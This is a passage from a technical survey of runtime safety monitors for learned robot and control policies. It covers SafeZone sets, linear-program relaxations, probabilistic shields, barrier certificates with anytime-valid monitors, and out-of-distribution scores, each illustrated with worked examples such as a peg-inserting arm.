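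Now split the runs into those that leave F* and those that stay inside it. Runs that leave F* have a total probability of at most ρ, so the expected number of bad states they add is at most ρ/Z. While the algorithm is still going, Δ(F) is more than 2ρ. At most ρ of this can come from runs that leave F*, so more than ρ comes from runs that stay inside F*. These runs add only good states, and on average they add more than ρ/Z of them. Hence

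E[bad states added] ≤ E[good states added]

at every acceptance. The good states come to at most k* in total, so the expected size of F is at most 2k*.

The trace gives a numerical check. Let ρ = 0.2, and let F* be all the hospital states except wards 5 and 6. After the first accepted run, F contains the dock, the lobby and ward 3. A run stays inside F* but leaves F with probability 0.7, and goes to ward 5 or 6 with probability 0.2. Z is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the next accepted run adds, on average, one good state and about 0.29 bad ones.

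This argument requires only independent sample runs from a fixed distribution. It does not require the Markov property, so the algorithm still works if the state description leaves out part of the history within a run. Wear that builds up from one run to the next violates the assumption of a fixed distribution, because it changes the distribution of later runs.

The factor of 2 comes from the stopping rule, and an engineer can change it by choosing a different stopping threshold. If the algorithm stops at (1 + κ)ρ for some κ > 0, then good runs account for more than κρ of the escape probability until it stops. The expected number of bad states is then at most 1/κ times the number of good ones, and the expected size of the set is at most (1 + 1/κ)k*. For example, stopping at 3ρ guarantees an expected size of at most 1.5k*, and stopping at 1.5ρ guarantees at most 3k*.

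These limits are of little use when k* is large. The hospital robot has ten states and k*(0.2) = 8, so a guarantee of at most 16 states rules nothing out, though the algorithm may still do well. The guarantee is useful when a small set exists and the state space is much larger.

### How many runs it takes

An average of at most 2k* still allows an unlucky result, so Cohen and colleagues execute the algorithm several times and keep the smallest set. Their main theorem states that about 1/δ executions, up to a constant factor, are enough to give, with probability at least 0.99, a set F with

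Δ(F) ≤ 2ρ + 2ε and |F| ≤ (2 + δ)k*

One ε comes from the stopping rule and the other from the error in the last estimate.

For δ = 1/3, they use 6 ln 300 executions, or about 35. The average is at most 2k*, so a single execution exceeds (7/3)k* with probability at most 6/7, since a higher probability would push the average above 2k*. The chance that all 35 exceed (7/3)k* is at most about (6/7)³⁵, or 0.5%.

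| Method | Escape probability at most | Size at most | Needs besides ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on visits | 2ρ | k*H/ρ (in fact k*(H + 1)) | Visit probabilities and k* |
| Visited set | 2ρ | O(k*H ln k*) | Sample runs and k* |
| Likeliest states at each step | ρH | k* | Visit probabilities and a layered chain |
| Finding SafeZone | 2ρ + 2ε | (2 + δ)k* | Sample runs |

The number of sample runs for the whole procedure is

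O( (k*/(δ²ε²)) · ln(k*/δ) + Hk*/(ρδ²) )

The second term covers the samples needed to find runs to add. Until the algorithm stops, a sampled run escapes F with probability above 2ρ, and the algorithm accepts an escaping run with probability at least 1/H, so each acceptance takes at most H/(2ρ) samples on average. The first term covers the samples needed to estimate Δ(F) after every acceptance, and it is usually the larger of the two because of the ε².

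Each estimate relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. Let λ be the failure probability that the engineer accepts for one execution. Estimate number j may be wrong by more than ε with probability λⱼ = 3λ/(2π²j²). These probabilities shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds λ/4, however many estimates the algorithm makes. The first estimate takes

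(1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/λ₁), with λ₁ = 3λ/(2π²)

runs. For λ = 0.05 that is about 28,000 runs at ε = 0.01 and about 2.8 million at ε = 0.001. An arm that assembles 1,000 products in a shift would need 28 shifts for the one and 2,800 for the other.

The looser setting, ε = 0.01, often gives too weak a guarantee. If the operator wants ρ = 0.01, it guarantees only that at most 4% of runs escape, or up to 40 alerts per shift instead of ten. Using ε = 0.001 lowers the bound to 2.2%.

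That is the number of runs needed for a single estimate. If F grows through 100 accepted runs, the estimates at ε = 0.01 take about 6.4 million runs. The theorem with δ = 1/3 needs 35 executions with a stricter λ in each, which brings the total to more than 300 million runs. That many may be possible in a fast simulator but hardly on an assembly line.

In practice an engineer could use far fewer runs. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an escape probability near one half, but the decision to stop depends on values near 2ρ. If the true escape probability is 0.02, a normal approximation suggests that about 220,000 runs would give the same accuracy as the 2.8 million. Early estimates also need less precision, because a few hundred runs are enough to tell that an escape probability of 0.9 is too high.

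The growth in the number of samples with k* is harder to avoid. Cohen and colleagues consider a chain in which k* − 1 different short runs are equally likely and have a total probability of 1 − ρ. A learner has to see these runs to know which states they visit, so it needs at least roughly k* samples.

### Choosing sets with a small union

Suppose the engineer has recorded N runs and wants the smallest set of states that contains a share 1 − ρ of them. The engineer must then pick (1 − ρ)N runs that together visit as few states as possible. This is the minimum p-union problem, in which the task is to choose p of m given sets so that their union is as small as possible. *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* (Chlamtáč, Dinitz and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that always finds a union at most 2√m times the smallest, or 200 times for 10,000 recorded runs.

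The best known approximation factor for the general problem is much lower, but it still grows with the number of sets, m. Ran and Zhang (2022), in *Approximation Algorithm for Minimum p Union Under a Geometric Setting*, give it as roughly m^(1/4), or about 10 for 10,000 runs. Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev (2016), in *Minimizing the Union*, argue that no efficient algorithm can do better in general if an unproven conjecture holds.

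A factor of 2 for SafeZones does not contradict this, because minimum p-union requires p sets, while Finding SafeZone may let twice as many runs escape. That allowance is probably necessary for a constant factor. Suppose a run on a graph with m edges ends in a dummy state with probability 1 − q, where q is at most one half, and otherwise picks a random edge as described earlier. If ρ = q(1 − p/m), a set that includes the dummy state is ρ-safe exactly when it contains at least p edges. An algorithm that kept the escape probability at ρ and the size within a constant factor of k* would therefore find nearly the smallest group of vertices that contains p edges. Chlamtáč and colleagues report that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can do this.

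Cohen and colleagues left open whether anyone can improve their two factors. If that belief is correct, the factor on the escape probability can't be reduced to exactly 1 while the factor on size stays constant.

Some special cases are easier. Chlamtáč and colleagues show that dynamic programming finds the best set exactly if the states lie on a line and every run covers an unbroken stretch of it, as with a robot that moves along a single rail. For sets of points that lie inside squares of equal size, Ran and Zhang find at least p/(1 + ε) sets whose union is at most four times the smallest.

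This second guarantee is weaker for monitoring than it sounds, because its tolerance ε applies to the number of runs that stay in the set, not the number that leave it. With a target of 99% and ε = 0.1, it allows coverage to drop to 90%, which would raise the share of runs that trigger alerts from 1% to 10%.

### A linear program with the same factors

Gollapudi and colleagues reach the factors 2 and 2 by another route, without citing the SafeZone paper. Applied to N recorded runs, their method gives each state s a number xₛ and each run i a number zᵢ, all between 0 and 1. It then solves this linear program:

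minimise Σₛ xₛ

subject to zᵢ ≤ xₛ for every state s in run i, and (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ ≥ 1 − ρ

If every xₛ and zᵢ had to be 0 or 1, this would be the original problem, with xₛ = 1 meaning that the set includes state s and zᵢ = 1 meaning that it contains all of run i. Allowing fractions makes the program efficient to solve and cannot raise the minimum, so the minimum is at most k, the size of the smallest set that contains a share 1 − ρ of the recorded runs.

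The last step is to keep every state with xₛ ≥ 1/2. The proof of both factors is short:

- **Size.** Each state in the set contributes at least 1/2 to the sum Σₛ xₛ. The sum is at most k, so the set has at most 2k states.
- **Escapes.** If run i escapes, one of its states has a value below 1/2, so zᵢ is below 1/2 and 1 − zᵢ is above 1/2. The average of 1 − zᵢ over all runs is at most ρ, so fewer than a share 2ρ of the runs can escape.

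Replacing the cut-off of 1/2 with κ/(1 + κ) gives factors of 1 + κ for escapes and 1 + 1/κ for size. Finding SafeZone achieves the same factors when it stops at (1 + κ)ρ, but its limit on size holds only on average, while this one always holds.

Gollapudi and colleagues prove that the program has an optimal solution that mixes two sets, a smaller one inside a larger one. Every state in the smaller set has the value 1, and every other state in the larger set has the same value α, so the cut-off selects either the whole smaller set or the whole larger one.

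If α is at least 1/2, the method selects the larger set, which has at most 2k states and an escape rate of at most ρ on the recorded runs. If α is below 1/2, it selects the smaller set, which has at most k states and an escape rate below 2ρ. So only one of the two bounds, on size or on escape rate, is doubled, and the data determine which one.

The hospital robot shows both cases, if the recorded runs occur in their true proportions. At ρ = 0.2, the solution gives the dock, the corridor and the pharmacy the value 1, and the lobby and all six wards the value 2/3. The sum is about 7.7, slightly below the true minimum of 8. The cut-off selects all ten states, so no run escapes. At ρ = 0.4, the lobby and the wards get only 1/3, so the cut-off selects only the three states of the pharmacy run, and the escape rate is 0.6. Both sets satisfy the guarantee, but neither would please an engineer. The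 six states that Finding SafeZone typically returns, with an escape probability of 0.4, look more useful.

The same paper shows how to get the sets for every ρ at once by solving a series of minimum-cut problems, which involve finding the connections with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. The resulting sets are nested, so lowering ρ never removes states. The smallest possible sets for each level of coverage aren't always nested. Suppose two routes of two segments each carry 30% of the traffic and a route of three segments carries 40%. The smallest set that covers 60% consists of the two short routes, but the smallest set that covers 70% drops one of them and adds the long one.

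### From recorded runs to new ones

The linear program's guarantee applies only to the recorded runs, but a monitor has to handle new ones. When Gollapudi and colleagues recorded 100 taxi trips from Porto's airport to the city centre, even the set of all states visited on those trips contained only about half of 100 further trips. Finding SafeZone avoids this problem by testing F on fresh runs after each change, so it needs many runs.

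One remedy is to record so many runs that the escape rate in the sample is close to the true escape probability for every possible set at once. Gollapudi and colleagues show that the number of runs needed for an error of at most α is proportional to |S|/α². By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3.5 million runs are enough for 1,000 states, α = 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%.

The engineer would then solve the program with a limit of ρ + α, so that the true best set remains feasible on the sample. The result has either at most 2k* states and an escape probability of at most ρ + 2α, or at most k* states and an escape probability of at most 2ρ + 3α. This improves on one of Cohen and colleagues' two factors in every case and needs no repeated executions.

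Computing time may then become the obstacle. The minimum-cut method's computing time grows with the square of the total number of distinct runs and states. In the experiments of Gollapudi and colleagues, which used at most 100 training routes, the linear program took less than a minute, but several million distinct runs would take much longer. Finding SafeZone only has to look up each state in a table.

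The other remedy is to compute the nested sets from half of the runs and then pick the smallest set that contains enough of the other half. This technique comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate predictions on held-out data. For a record of any length, it guarantees that the next run stays inside the set with at least the chosen probability. However, a short record may produce a very large set, and the guarantee on size holds only when the number of runs is again on the order of |S|/α².

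An engineer who has chosen a set by any method can estimate its escape probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, by testing it on about 18,000 fresh runs. The runs have to be fresh because those used to choose the set usually leave it less often than new ones do. Like the conformal guarantee, this estimate relies on future runs resembling the recorded ones, which they would not if the gripper became worn.

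## Monitors built on written safety constraints

A SafeZone monitor misses harm that the policy causes routinely, such as when the badly adjusted arm jams pegs. An engineer who writes the rule "no jammed pegs" gets an alert on the first run with a jam, and the alerts stop once a technician repairs the gripper. The rule doesn't depend on how the policy usually behaves because it defines the harm directly, so it remains valid after retraining.

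A written rule can also help prevent harm. If the engineer knows how likely each action is to lead to a jam, a monitor can check each action before the arm carries it out and substitute a safer one if needed. A list of usual states offers no basis for choosing the substitute.

Some hazards are obvious enough that people can write rules against them without first watching a policy run. Researchers test rule-based monitors on drones and ships that might collide and on robot arms that might leave their workspace. Cohen and colleagues object that someone has to know the requirements beforehand, and on an assembly line nobody may have thought of the upside-down casing. Their objection shows that a few written rules will be incomplete. That is a reason to add a second kind of monitor, but hardly a reason to omit a rule against collisions.

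### Three ways to write the limit

A constrained Markov decision process attaches a cost to each step as well as a reward. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d:

maximise E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Suppose the cost is the number of seconds for which the arm presses too hard on a casing, and the limit on the average cost per run is d = 1. A policy meets this limit if it presses too hard for one second on every run, or if it never does so on 999 runs and then does so for 1,000 seconds on the next. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) consider limiting only the average often inappropriate where safety is critical. Such a limit also suits a monitor badly, because a single run cannot show that the average is too high.

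Another option is to limit the probability that a run ever reaches a bad state:

Pr[τ reaches a bad state] ≤ ν

Limiting the probability that a run reaches a bad state is the same as limiting its expected cost, if the cost is 1 when the run first reaches a bad state and 0 at every other step. The objection that an expected-cost limit constrains only the average over runs therefore applies mainly to costs that can accumulate within a run.

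The strictest option is a rule that must always hold, so that ν = 0. The peg-inserting arm could not satisfy "never drop a peg", because it drops even straight pegs 2% of the time. A slow robot with good brakes may well satisfy "never hit a wall".

Rules can also cover sequences, such as the three moderate pushes in a row that might crack a casing. Goodall and Belardinelli handle such rules with an automaton, a simple device that moves between a few internal states as the run proceeds. Here it would count consecutive pushes, return to zero when the arm does anything else, and mark the run as unsafe at three. The engineer adds this count to the arm's state, so that three pushes in a row becomes an ordinary bad state and any method for avoiding bad states works on it. This makes the state space at most four times as large.

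### A probabilistic shield for the peg arm

A shield that limits probabilities needs the transition probabilities P′(s, a, s′). The engineer builds it in four steps:

1. Mark the bad states. For the peg arm these are "jammed" and "on floor", which get a risk of 1. "Seated" gets a risk of 0.
2. For every other state, compute V(s), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy could achieve from there.
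3. For every action, compute Q(s, a), the risk if the arm takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. Block any action whose risk is above a chosen limit, and replace it with the safest one.

The two quantities define each other:

Q(s, a) = Σ P′(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

V(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s

The arm has only one possible action when the peg is straight, so V(straight) = 0.02. It has two when the peg is askew. Let the limit be 0.1.

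| Action with an askew peg | Calculation | Risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrip | 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 | 0.069 | Allowed |
| Push anyway | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 | Blocked |

The shield reduces the number of jammed or dropped pegs from about 28 in 1,000 runs to about 25. It eliminates the four jams, but drops increase slightly because the arm regrips more often. The improvement is small because 18 of the 28 failures are straight pegs that fall on their way to the hole, which no choice of action prevents.

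The shield can block the safer action if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose the gripper wears until it drops half the pegs it regrips. Regripping then has a risk of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51, so pushing is safer. But the shield still uses the old probabilities, so it blocks pushing and forces the policy to regrip.

### Small risks that add up

The limit in step 4 applies to one action at a time, but the operator cares about the whole run. For example, a delivery robot might have the option of a shortcut at each of ten crossings. Each shortcut carries a 3% risk of collision, and each detour carries none. A shield that blocks actions above 5% allows all ten shortcuts, and the robot collides in 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of its runs.

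The "δ-shield", a standard design, allows a choice only if its risk is at most 1/δ times the lowest achievable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule guarantees no limit on total risk. The rule can also be too strict. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, the limit is zero too, so the shield blocks every choice that carries any risk. This was the case in all of the paper's test environments.

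A variant with an additive margin did not solve the problem. In a test where a device had to serve requests before its battery ran out, the variant blocked nothing, and the policy reached a bad state in 47.9% of runs, compared with limits of 1%, 5% and 20%.

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the permitted risk ε equally among the T steps of a run, so each step's share is ε/T. Their shield allows an action only if the risk of taking it and then switching to a cautious backup policy is below that step's share. With ε = 5% and ten crossings, each share is 0.5%, so the shield blocks every shortcut. This is stricter than necessary, because the robot could take one shortcut and stay within 5%.

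It seems better to keep a running account of the risk taken so far, but whether an action keeps a policy within its risk limit can also depend on what the policy would do in situations the run never reaches. Suppose a robot arrives at either a left or a right junction, with equal probability. At each junction it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and it may collide in at most 50% of runs. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one of the junctions collides in half of its runs, which just meets the limit. A policy that takes the shortcut at whichever junction it reaches always collides.

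In each run, the shield observes the policy's choice at only one junction. If it allows both shortcuts, a policy that takes both collides every time. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, so no shield can always both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. When a rule must always hold, a classical shield does both by blocking every action after which the system could no longer be certain of avoiding a bad state.

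The dilemma arises because a shield has to work for any policy. An engineer who has a frozen policy and knows the transition probabilities can avoid the dilemma by repeating the earlier sink calculation with the bad states as the sink. This gives the policy's exact total risk. If that risk is below the limit, the policy needs no shield as long as the probabilities stay the same.

When the policy is unknown or may change, the shield needs an assumption about how the policy acts in branches it hasn't observed. The "optimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible there, so it never interferes with an acceptable policy but may let the total exceed the limit. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst, so it always enforces the limit, but in their experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

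Their best results come from shields that choose in advance which risks to allow. At the two junctions, such a shield might allow the left shortcut and always block the right one. The researchers start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through recorded choices one by one, adding each to the allowed list if the worst policy the list would then permit still meets the limit. They can also update the list during deployment, but only between runs, because the guarantee no longer holds if the list changes during a run.

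One test used a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety and reached a bad state in 24% of runs. The limit was 20%.

| Shield | Runs that reach a bad state | Share of the drone's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield with an additive margin | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built up during deployment | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The gain depends on the policy. For a drone that chose its actions at random, the built-up shields allowed no more than the classical one, presumably because a random policy rarely repeats a history. All of these shields also require the full table of transition probabilities.

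### Barrier certificates

A table of risks is impossible when a state consists of 25 continuous numbers. A barrier certificate replaces it with a function B that assigns a number to every state. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions:

1. B(x) is never negative.
2. B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

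If all three hold, a run that starts in x₀ reaches an unsafe state with probability at most B(x₀), because the average of B over all runs cannot rise above its starting value. If that value is 0.03, B can reach 1 in at most 3% of runs.

For the peg arm, one valid certificate is the risk under its actual policy. This risk is 0.02 for a straight peg, about 0.102 for an askew one and about 0.028 in the tray, which matches the 28 failures in 1,000 runs. Any other function that meets the conditions is also valid, although a looser one gives a weaker guarantee.

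For complex systems, engineers usually train a neural network to serve as B. The training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so they may fail at other states. They may also fail when the real system differs from the simulator. Researchers therefore check the conditions during runs.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, do this for systems without randomness. They reverse the sign, so that B is negative in unsafe states and starts at zero or above. While B is not negative, it must not fall too fast. With observations every 0.1 seconds, each value must be at least 90% of the one before, which keeps B from becoming negative. Their first monitor raises an alert as soon as an observed state breaks a condition. The second estimates how soon the system, at its greatest possible acceleration, could reach an unsafe state or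 break a condition.

The monitors were tested on a simulated parcel drone flying among 1,024 others. Before any repair, the drone stayed out of unsafe states 94% of the time, but the condition on B's rate of decrease held only 45% of the time. An operator alerted at every breach would have received alerts more than half the time, even though the drone was rarely in an unsafe state.

The breaches were more useful as training data. When Yu and colleagues retrained the policy and the certificate on the states that their first monitor had flagged, the drone stayed out of unsafe states 99.1% of the time, compared with 96.6% when they retrained only on states that were already unsafe. They point out that a repaired policy is not guaranteed to be correct.

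### Betting against a certificate

When outcomes are random, one rise in B proves little, because condition 3 concerns an average. Cao and colleagues therefore let the monitor accumulate evidence as if it were betting against the certificate. The evidence M starts at 1. Before each step the monitor sets a stake λ, and after the step it updates

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ · (1 + λₜ · (B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)))

With a stake of 20, a rise in B from 0.02 to 0.03 multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies it by 0.8. The monitor raises its stake when B has recently been rising and sets it to zero when B has been falling. The stake never exceeds 1/B(xₜ), so the evidence cannot become negative.

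If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so the evidence doesn't grow on average, whatever stakes the monitor uses. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α during the run is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alert when the evidence reaches 20. The operator can check the evidence after every step without weakening the guarantee, which is why the method is called "anytime-valid".

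This guarantee counts an alert as a false alarm only if the certificate is still valid when the alert is raised, whether or not the run is harmless. In one simulated system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor then raised an alert on 47% of runs, although none of them left the safe region. An operator would consider all of those alerts false alarms.

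The monitor has no matching guarantee against misses. The stake is at most 1/B(xₜ), so if B rises at every step, the evidence can't exceed the last value of B divided by the first. If B climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1 and the run becomes unsafe, the evidence therefore reaches at most 5, well short of the 20 needed for an alarm, and the operator gets no warning. This is still reasonable as a test of the certificate, because a valid certificate with a starting value of 0.2 allows one run in five to become unsafe.

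Cao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states, using a valid certificate. With α = 0.05, the highest alert rate for any starting state was 0.9%, well within the bound.

They also tested the monitor on π0.5, a pre-trained robot policy, which had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A state counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 180° or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the box. That number fell to 19 when alerts locked the arm's joints. Runs without a fault produced no alerts.

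The researchers got this result by lowering the alert threshold early in each run, which raised the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, 40 runs left the box. In some of the remaining cases, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence.

The experiment also shows how narrow a written rule can be. Locking the arm kept it in the box but did not help the robot complete its task, which it did in 10 of the faulty runs with the lock and 12 without it. The rule also doesn't cover damage inside the box, such as the arm smashing the wine bottle there.

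### Looking for a way out from the policy's own states

Some methods combine a stated hazard with the states that a particular policy reaches. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, start from a learned policy's envelope, the set of all states that it can reach. They ask whether any policy could be certain of avoiding the stated bad states from a given state in the envelope. A SafeZone is also built from the states a policy reaches, but it depends on how often the policy visits them.

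This definition of safety covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. An action is unsafe if at least one of its outcomes is an unsafe state, and a state is unsafe if it is bad itself or if every action available in it is unsafe. A "fault" occurs when the policy picks an unsafe action in a safe state.

A car driving towards a wall can at first still brake in time. The fault is the step where the policy keeps driving, after which braking is no longer certain to work. A monitor that recognises faults could intervene at that step, long before the car hits the wall. Haider and colleagues looked for a similar moment when they replayed runs with dropped boxes, but they considered only whether stopping the arm would help, whereas Schmalz and Jain consider every possible response.

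To decide whether a state is safe, Schmalz and Jain's algorithm follows one candidate policy forwards from it. When the algorithm meets an unsafe state, it switches to another action in the earlier state, or marks that state as unsafe if no other action is left. It repeats the search until the candidate is safe or the original state turns out to be unsafe. The algorithm decided almost all test cases within a second, including some with 80 integer variables. The more obvious method works backwards from the bad states and takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but it ran out of memory in the tests because there were too many bad states to list.

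The method is meant for testing policies before deployment. An engineer could also use it for part of the inspection of a SafeZone, running it on every state in the set instead of judging each one by eye. However, it suits only hazards that good behaviour can rule out completely. It is useless for the peg arm, because there is always some chance that a straight peg will fall, so every state in which the peg is not yet seated counts as unsafe.

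### Learning the probabilities from runs

When a hazard can't be ruled out, the monitor needs probabilities, which engineers rarely have. The method of Skurka and colleagues learns them from simulated runs and estimates the risk of breaking a written rule within the next h steps. The engineer supplies the rule, the list of states and the physically possible transitions. The method counts how often each state follows another and gives each transition a probability interval instead of a single value. It then tests the monitor and collects more runs where the risk estimates are still too uncertain.

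During deployment, the monitor considers all the models that fit the intervals and reports the highest risk that any of them gives for the sensor readings so far. Take the plane that approaches a runway, and suppose the learned probability that a waiting vehicle has started to cross is between 0.02 and 0.10. The camera always recognises a waiting vehicle correctly, but it also reports 20% of crossing vehicles as waiting. If the true probability is q, then after a reading of "waiting" the vehicle is actually crossing with probability

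0.2q / (1 − 0.8q)

The risk is about 0.4% for q = 0.02 and about 2.2% for q = 0.10. The monitor reports 2.2%, so a pilot who wants an alert above 1% gets one, even though the true risk may be far lower.

Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the reported risk is at least as high as an ideal monitor would report given the exact probabilities. Too little data therefore leads to extra alerts rather than missed collisions. The proof no longer applies if conditions change and the true probabilities move outside the intervals, for example if ground crews at a new airport cross the runway more often than the simulated crews did.

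## Monitors that score how unusual a run is

A monitor that looks up states in a list works only if the same states recur. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025) studied an agent whose states do recur. The agent defends a simulated computer network whose state is a string of 52 bits, and only a small fraction of the possible strings ever occur. The researchers recorded 10,000 runs of 100 steps against each of two simulated attackers. Their monitor raises an alert when a combination of state, action and next state is not in the record. In 1,000 new runs against each attacker, the monitor raised an alert in 1.5% of runs against one and 0.1% of runs against the other.

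A stricter version of the monitor, which also flagged combinations with a recorded probability below 1 in 100,000, was useless because it raised alerts on 100% and 78% of runs. Each of these combinations is rare, but most runs contain at least one. If the probability is a share of the million recorded steps, the cutoff corresponds to fewer than ten occurrences.

The lookup fails when the state consists of continuous numbers, like the 25 that describe the arm in the pick-and-place study. If the record keeps enough decimals, practically no state recurs, so every new run leaves the visited set almost immediately. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors instead score how unusual the run currently is. Like a SafeZone, they need no written rules or examples of failure.

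### Grid cells and features

One remedy is to divide the range of each number into intervals and treat every combination of intervals as a single state. Finding SafeZone then works unchanged. Its guarantee still holds, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the Markov property, which merging states usually destroys. But dividing each of d numbers into m intervals produces mᵈ states. With ten intervals each, two numbers produce 100 states and 25 numbers produce 10²⁵.

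The policy never goes near most of these cells, but the number of ordinary cells can also grow exponentially. Suppose normal variation spreads each of the 25 numbers over two neighbouring intervals, independently of the others. That makes 2²⁵, or about 34 million, equally ordinary cells, and a record of a million states covers at most 3% of them. The next normal state will almost certainly fall in a new cell and raise an alert. If the numbers vary together, as the joints of an arm do in a repeated movement, the runs occupy far fewer cells and a grid may still work.

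Wider intervals reduce the number of cells but hide differences. If one interval covers every tilt from 0 to 10 degrees, a straight peg can share a cell with one tilted enough to jam.

Engineers can also shorten the description of each state before comparing states. They can pick a few relevant measurements by hand or compute features, which are numbers that summarise the original data. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) used a fixed random projection to compress about 1,600 binary pixels from a simple video game into 128 numbers. A neural network can instead learn features from examples. In each case, the monitor can't detect a change that the shorter description leaves out.

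### Distance from familiar states

The nearest-neighbour score of a state x is its distance to the closest recorded state:

z(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

Here x₁, …, xₙ are the recorded states. If the monitor flags scores above r, the familiar region consists of a ball of radius r around each recorded state. The score depends on the units, because the same difference in position counts for more in millimetres than in metres. A single odd state in the record makes every state within r of it count as familiar.

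Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, used this score on a real robot arm that had to reach a door handle. They recorded 3,700 camera images, some during normal runs and some while a person steered the arm. A neural network turned each image into 2,048 features. They chose the threshold using 692 labelled images, a fifth of them anomalous, although they note that normal images alone would be enough.

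On 467 further images, the monitor caught 82.3% of the 96 anomalous ones, and 73.8% of its alerts were correct. That is about 79 anomalies caught, 17 missed and 28 false alarms on 371 normal images. The monitor missed a collision between the gripper and the handle, presumably because a hard contact looks much like a gentle one. Some false alarms came from images blurred by the arm's motion.

The alerts triggered a recovery routine. The arm paused, then moved slightly if the anomaly persisted, and finally restarted from a position similar to ones that had worked before. When the researchers introduced anomalies, such as a hand in front of the handle, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with the monitor and recovery, and in none of 20 without them. In a second task, another robot put an apple-like object in a bowl. It succeeded in 15 of 25 disturbed trials with the monitor and in 12 of 25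 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither comparison shows how much of any improvement came from the monitor and how much came from getting a second attempt.

**Mahalanobis distance** solves the problem of units by measuring how far a state is from the average in relation to normal variation:

z(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the recorded states, and the matrix Σ describes how much the numbers in a state vary and how they vary together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. If the state is a single number and λ = 0, the score is the square of its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations.

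This score models the familiar region as an ellipse centered on the average state. If a robot mower drives in circles around a pond, its average position is the middle of the pond, so the score is lowest there even though the mower never enters the water.

It can also miss a fault in one of many sensors. With 25 independent, normally distributed readings, the average score is 25, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per step requires a threshold of about 44. If one sensor is wrong by three standard deviations, the average score rises only to 34.

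**Kernel density estimation** places a small bump on every recorded state and adds the bumps up:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n·hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

z(x) = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

K is the shape of the bump, h is its width, and ε prevents taking the logarithm of zero. If h is much smaller than the pond, the density in the middle is close to zero, so the mower gets a high score there.

In high dimensions, however, the bumps must be very wide to contain enough recorded states. Suppose the states are spread evenly over a cube and we want a smaller cube that contains 1% of them. In two dimensions, its sides are 10% as long as those of the full cube. In 25 dimensions, they are 83% as long, so the states counted as near x come from most of the range of each dimension.

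An **autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code f(x) and then reconstructs the input as g(f(x)). The score is the reconstruction error:

z(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Engineers train the network only on normal states, so it should reconstruct those best, but it may also reconstruct unfamiliar states well. Suppose the current in a motor, in amperes, is always twice the load in kilograms, and normal loads are between 1 and 2 kg. The network can store the load as its code and double it to recover the current. If it applies the same rule outside the normal range, it perfectly reconstructs a state with a dangerous load of 20 kg and a current of 40 amperes.

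### From a score to a set

A threshold c turns any of these scores into a set of familiar states, {x : z(x) ≤ c}. Statisticians have long studied the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data, called a minimum-volume set:

minimise volume(C) subject to Pr[x ∈ C] ≥ 1 − α

Here x is a single random state. If the true density p is known and has no flat parts, the best region contains all states with density above some level t. This is the reason for using density as a score.

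A one-class support vector machine finds such a region without estimating the density. It maps each state to a vector of features φ(x) and looks for a plane that separates most of the recorded states from the origin by a wide margin:

minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The vector w and the number b define the plane, and ξᵢ measures how far state i lies on the wrong side. The engineer sets ν, an upper limit on the share of recorded states that the region leaves out. The monitor flags x if w · φ(x) < b. With suitable features, the boundary in the original space can curve to follow the mower's ring around the pond.

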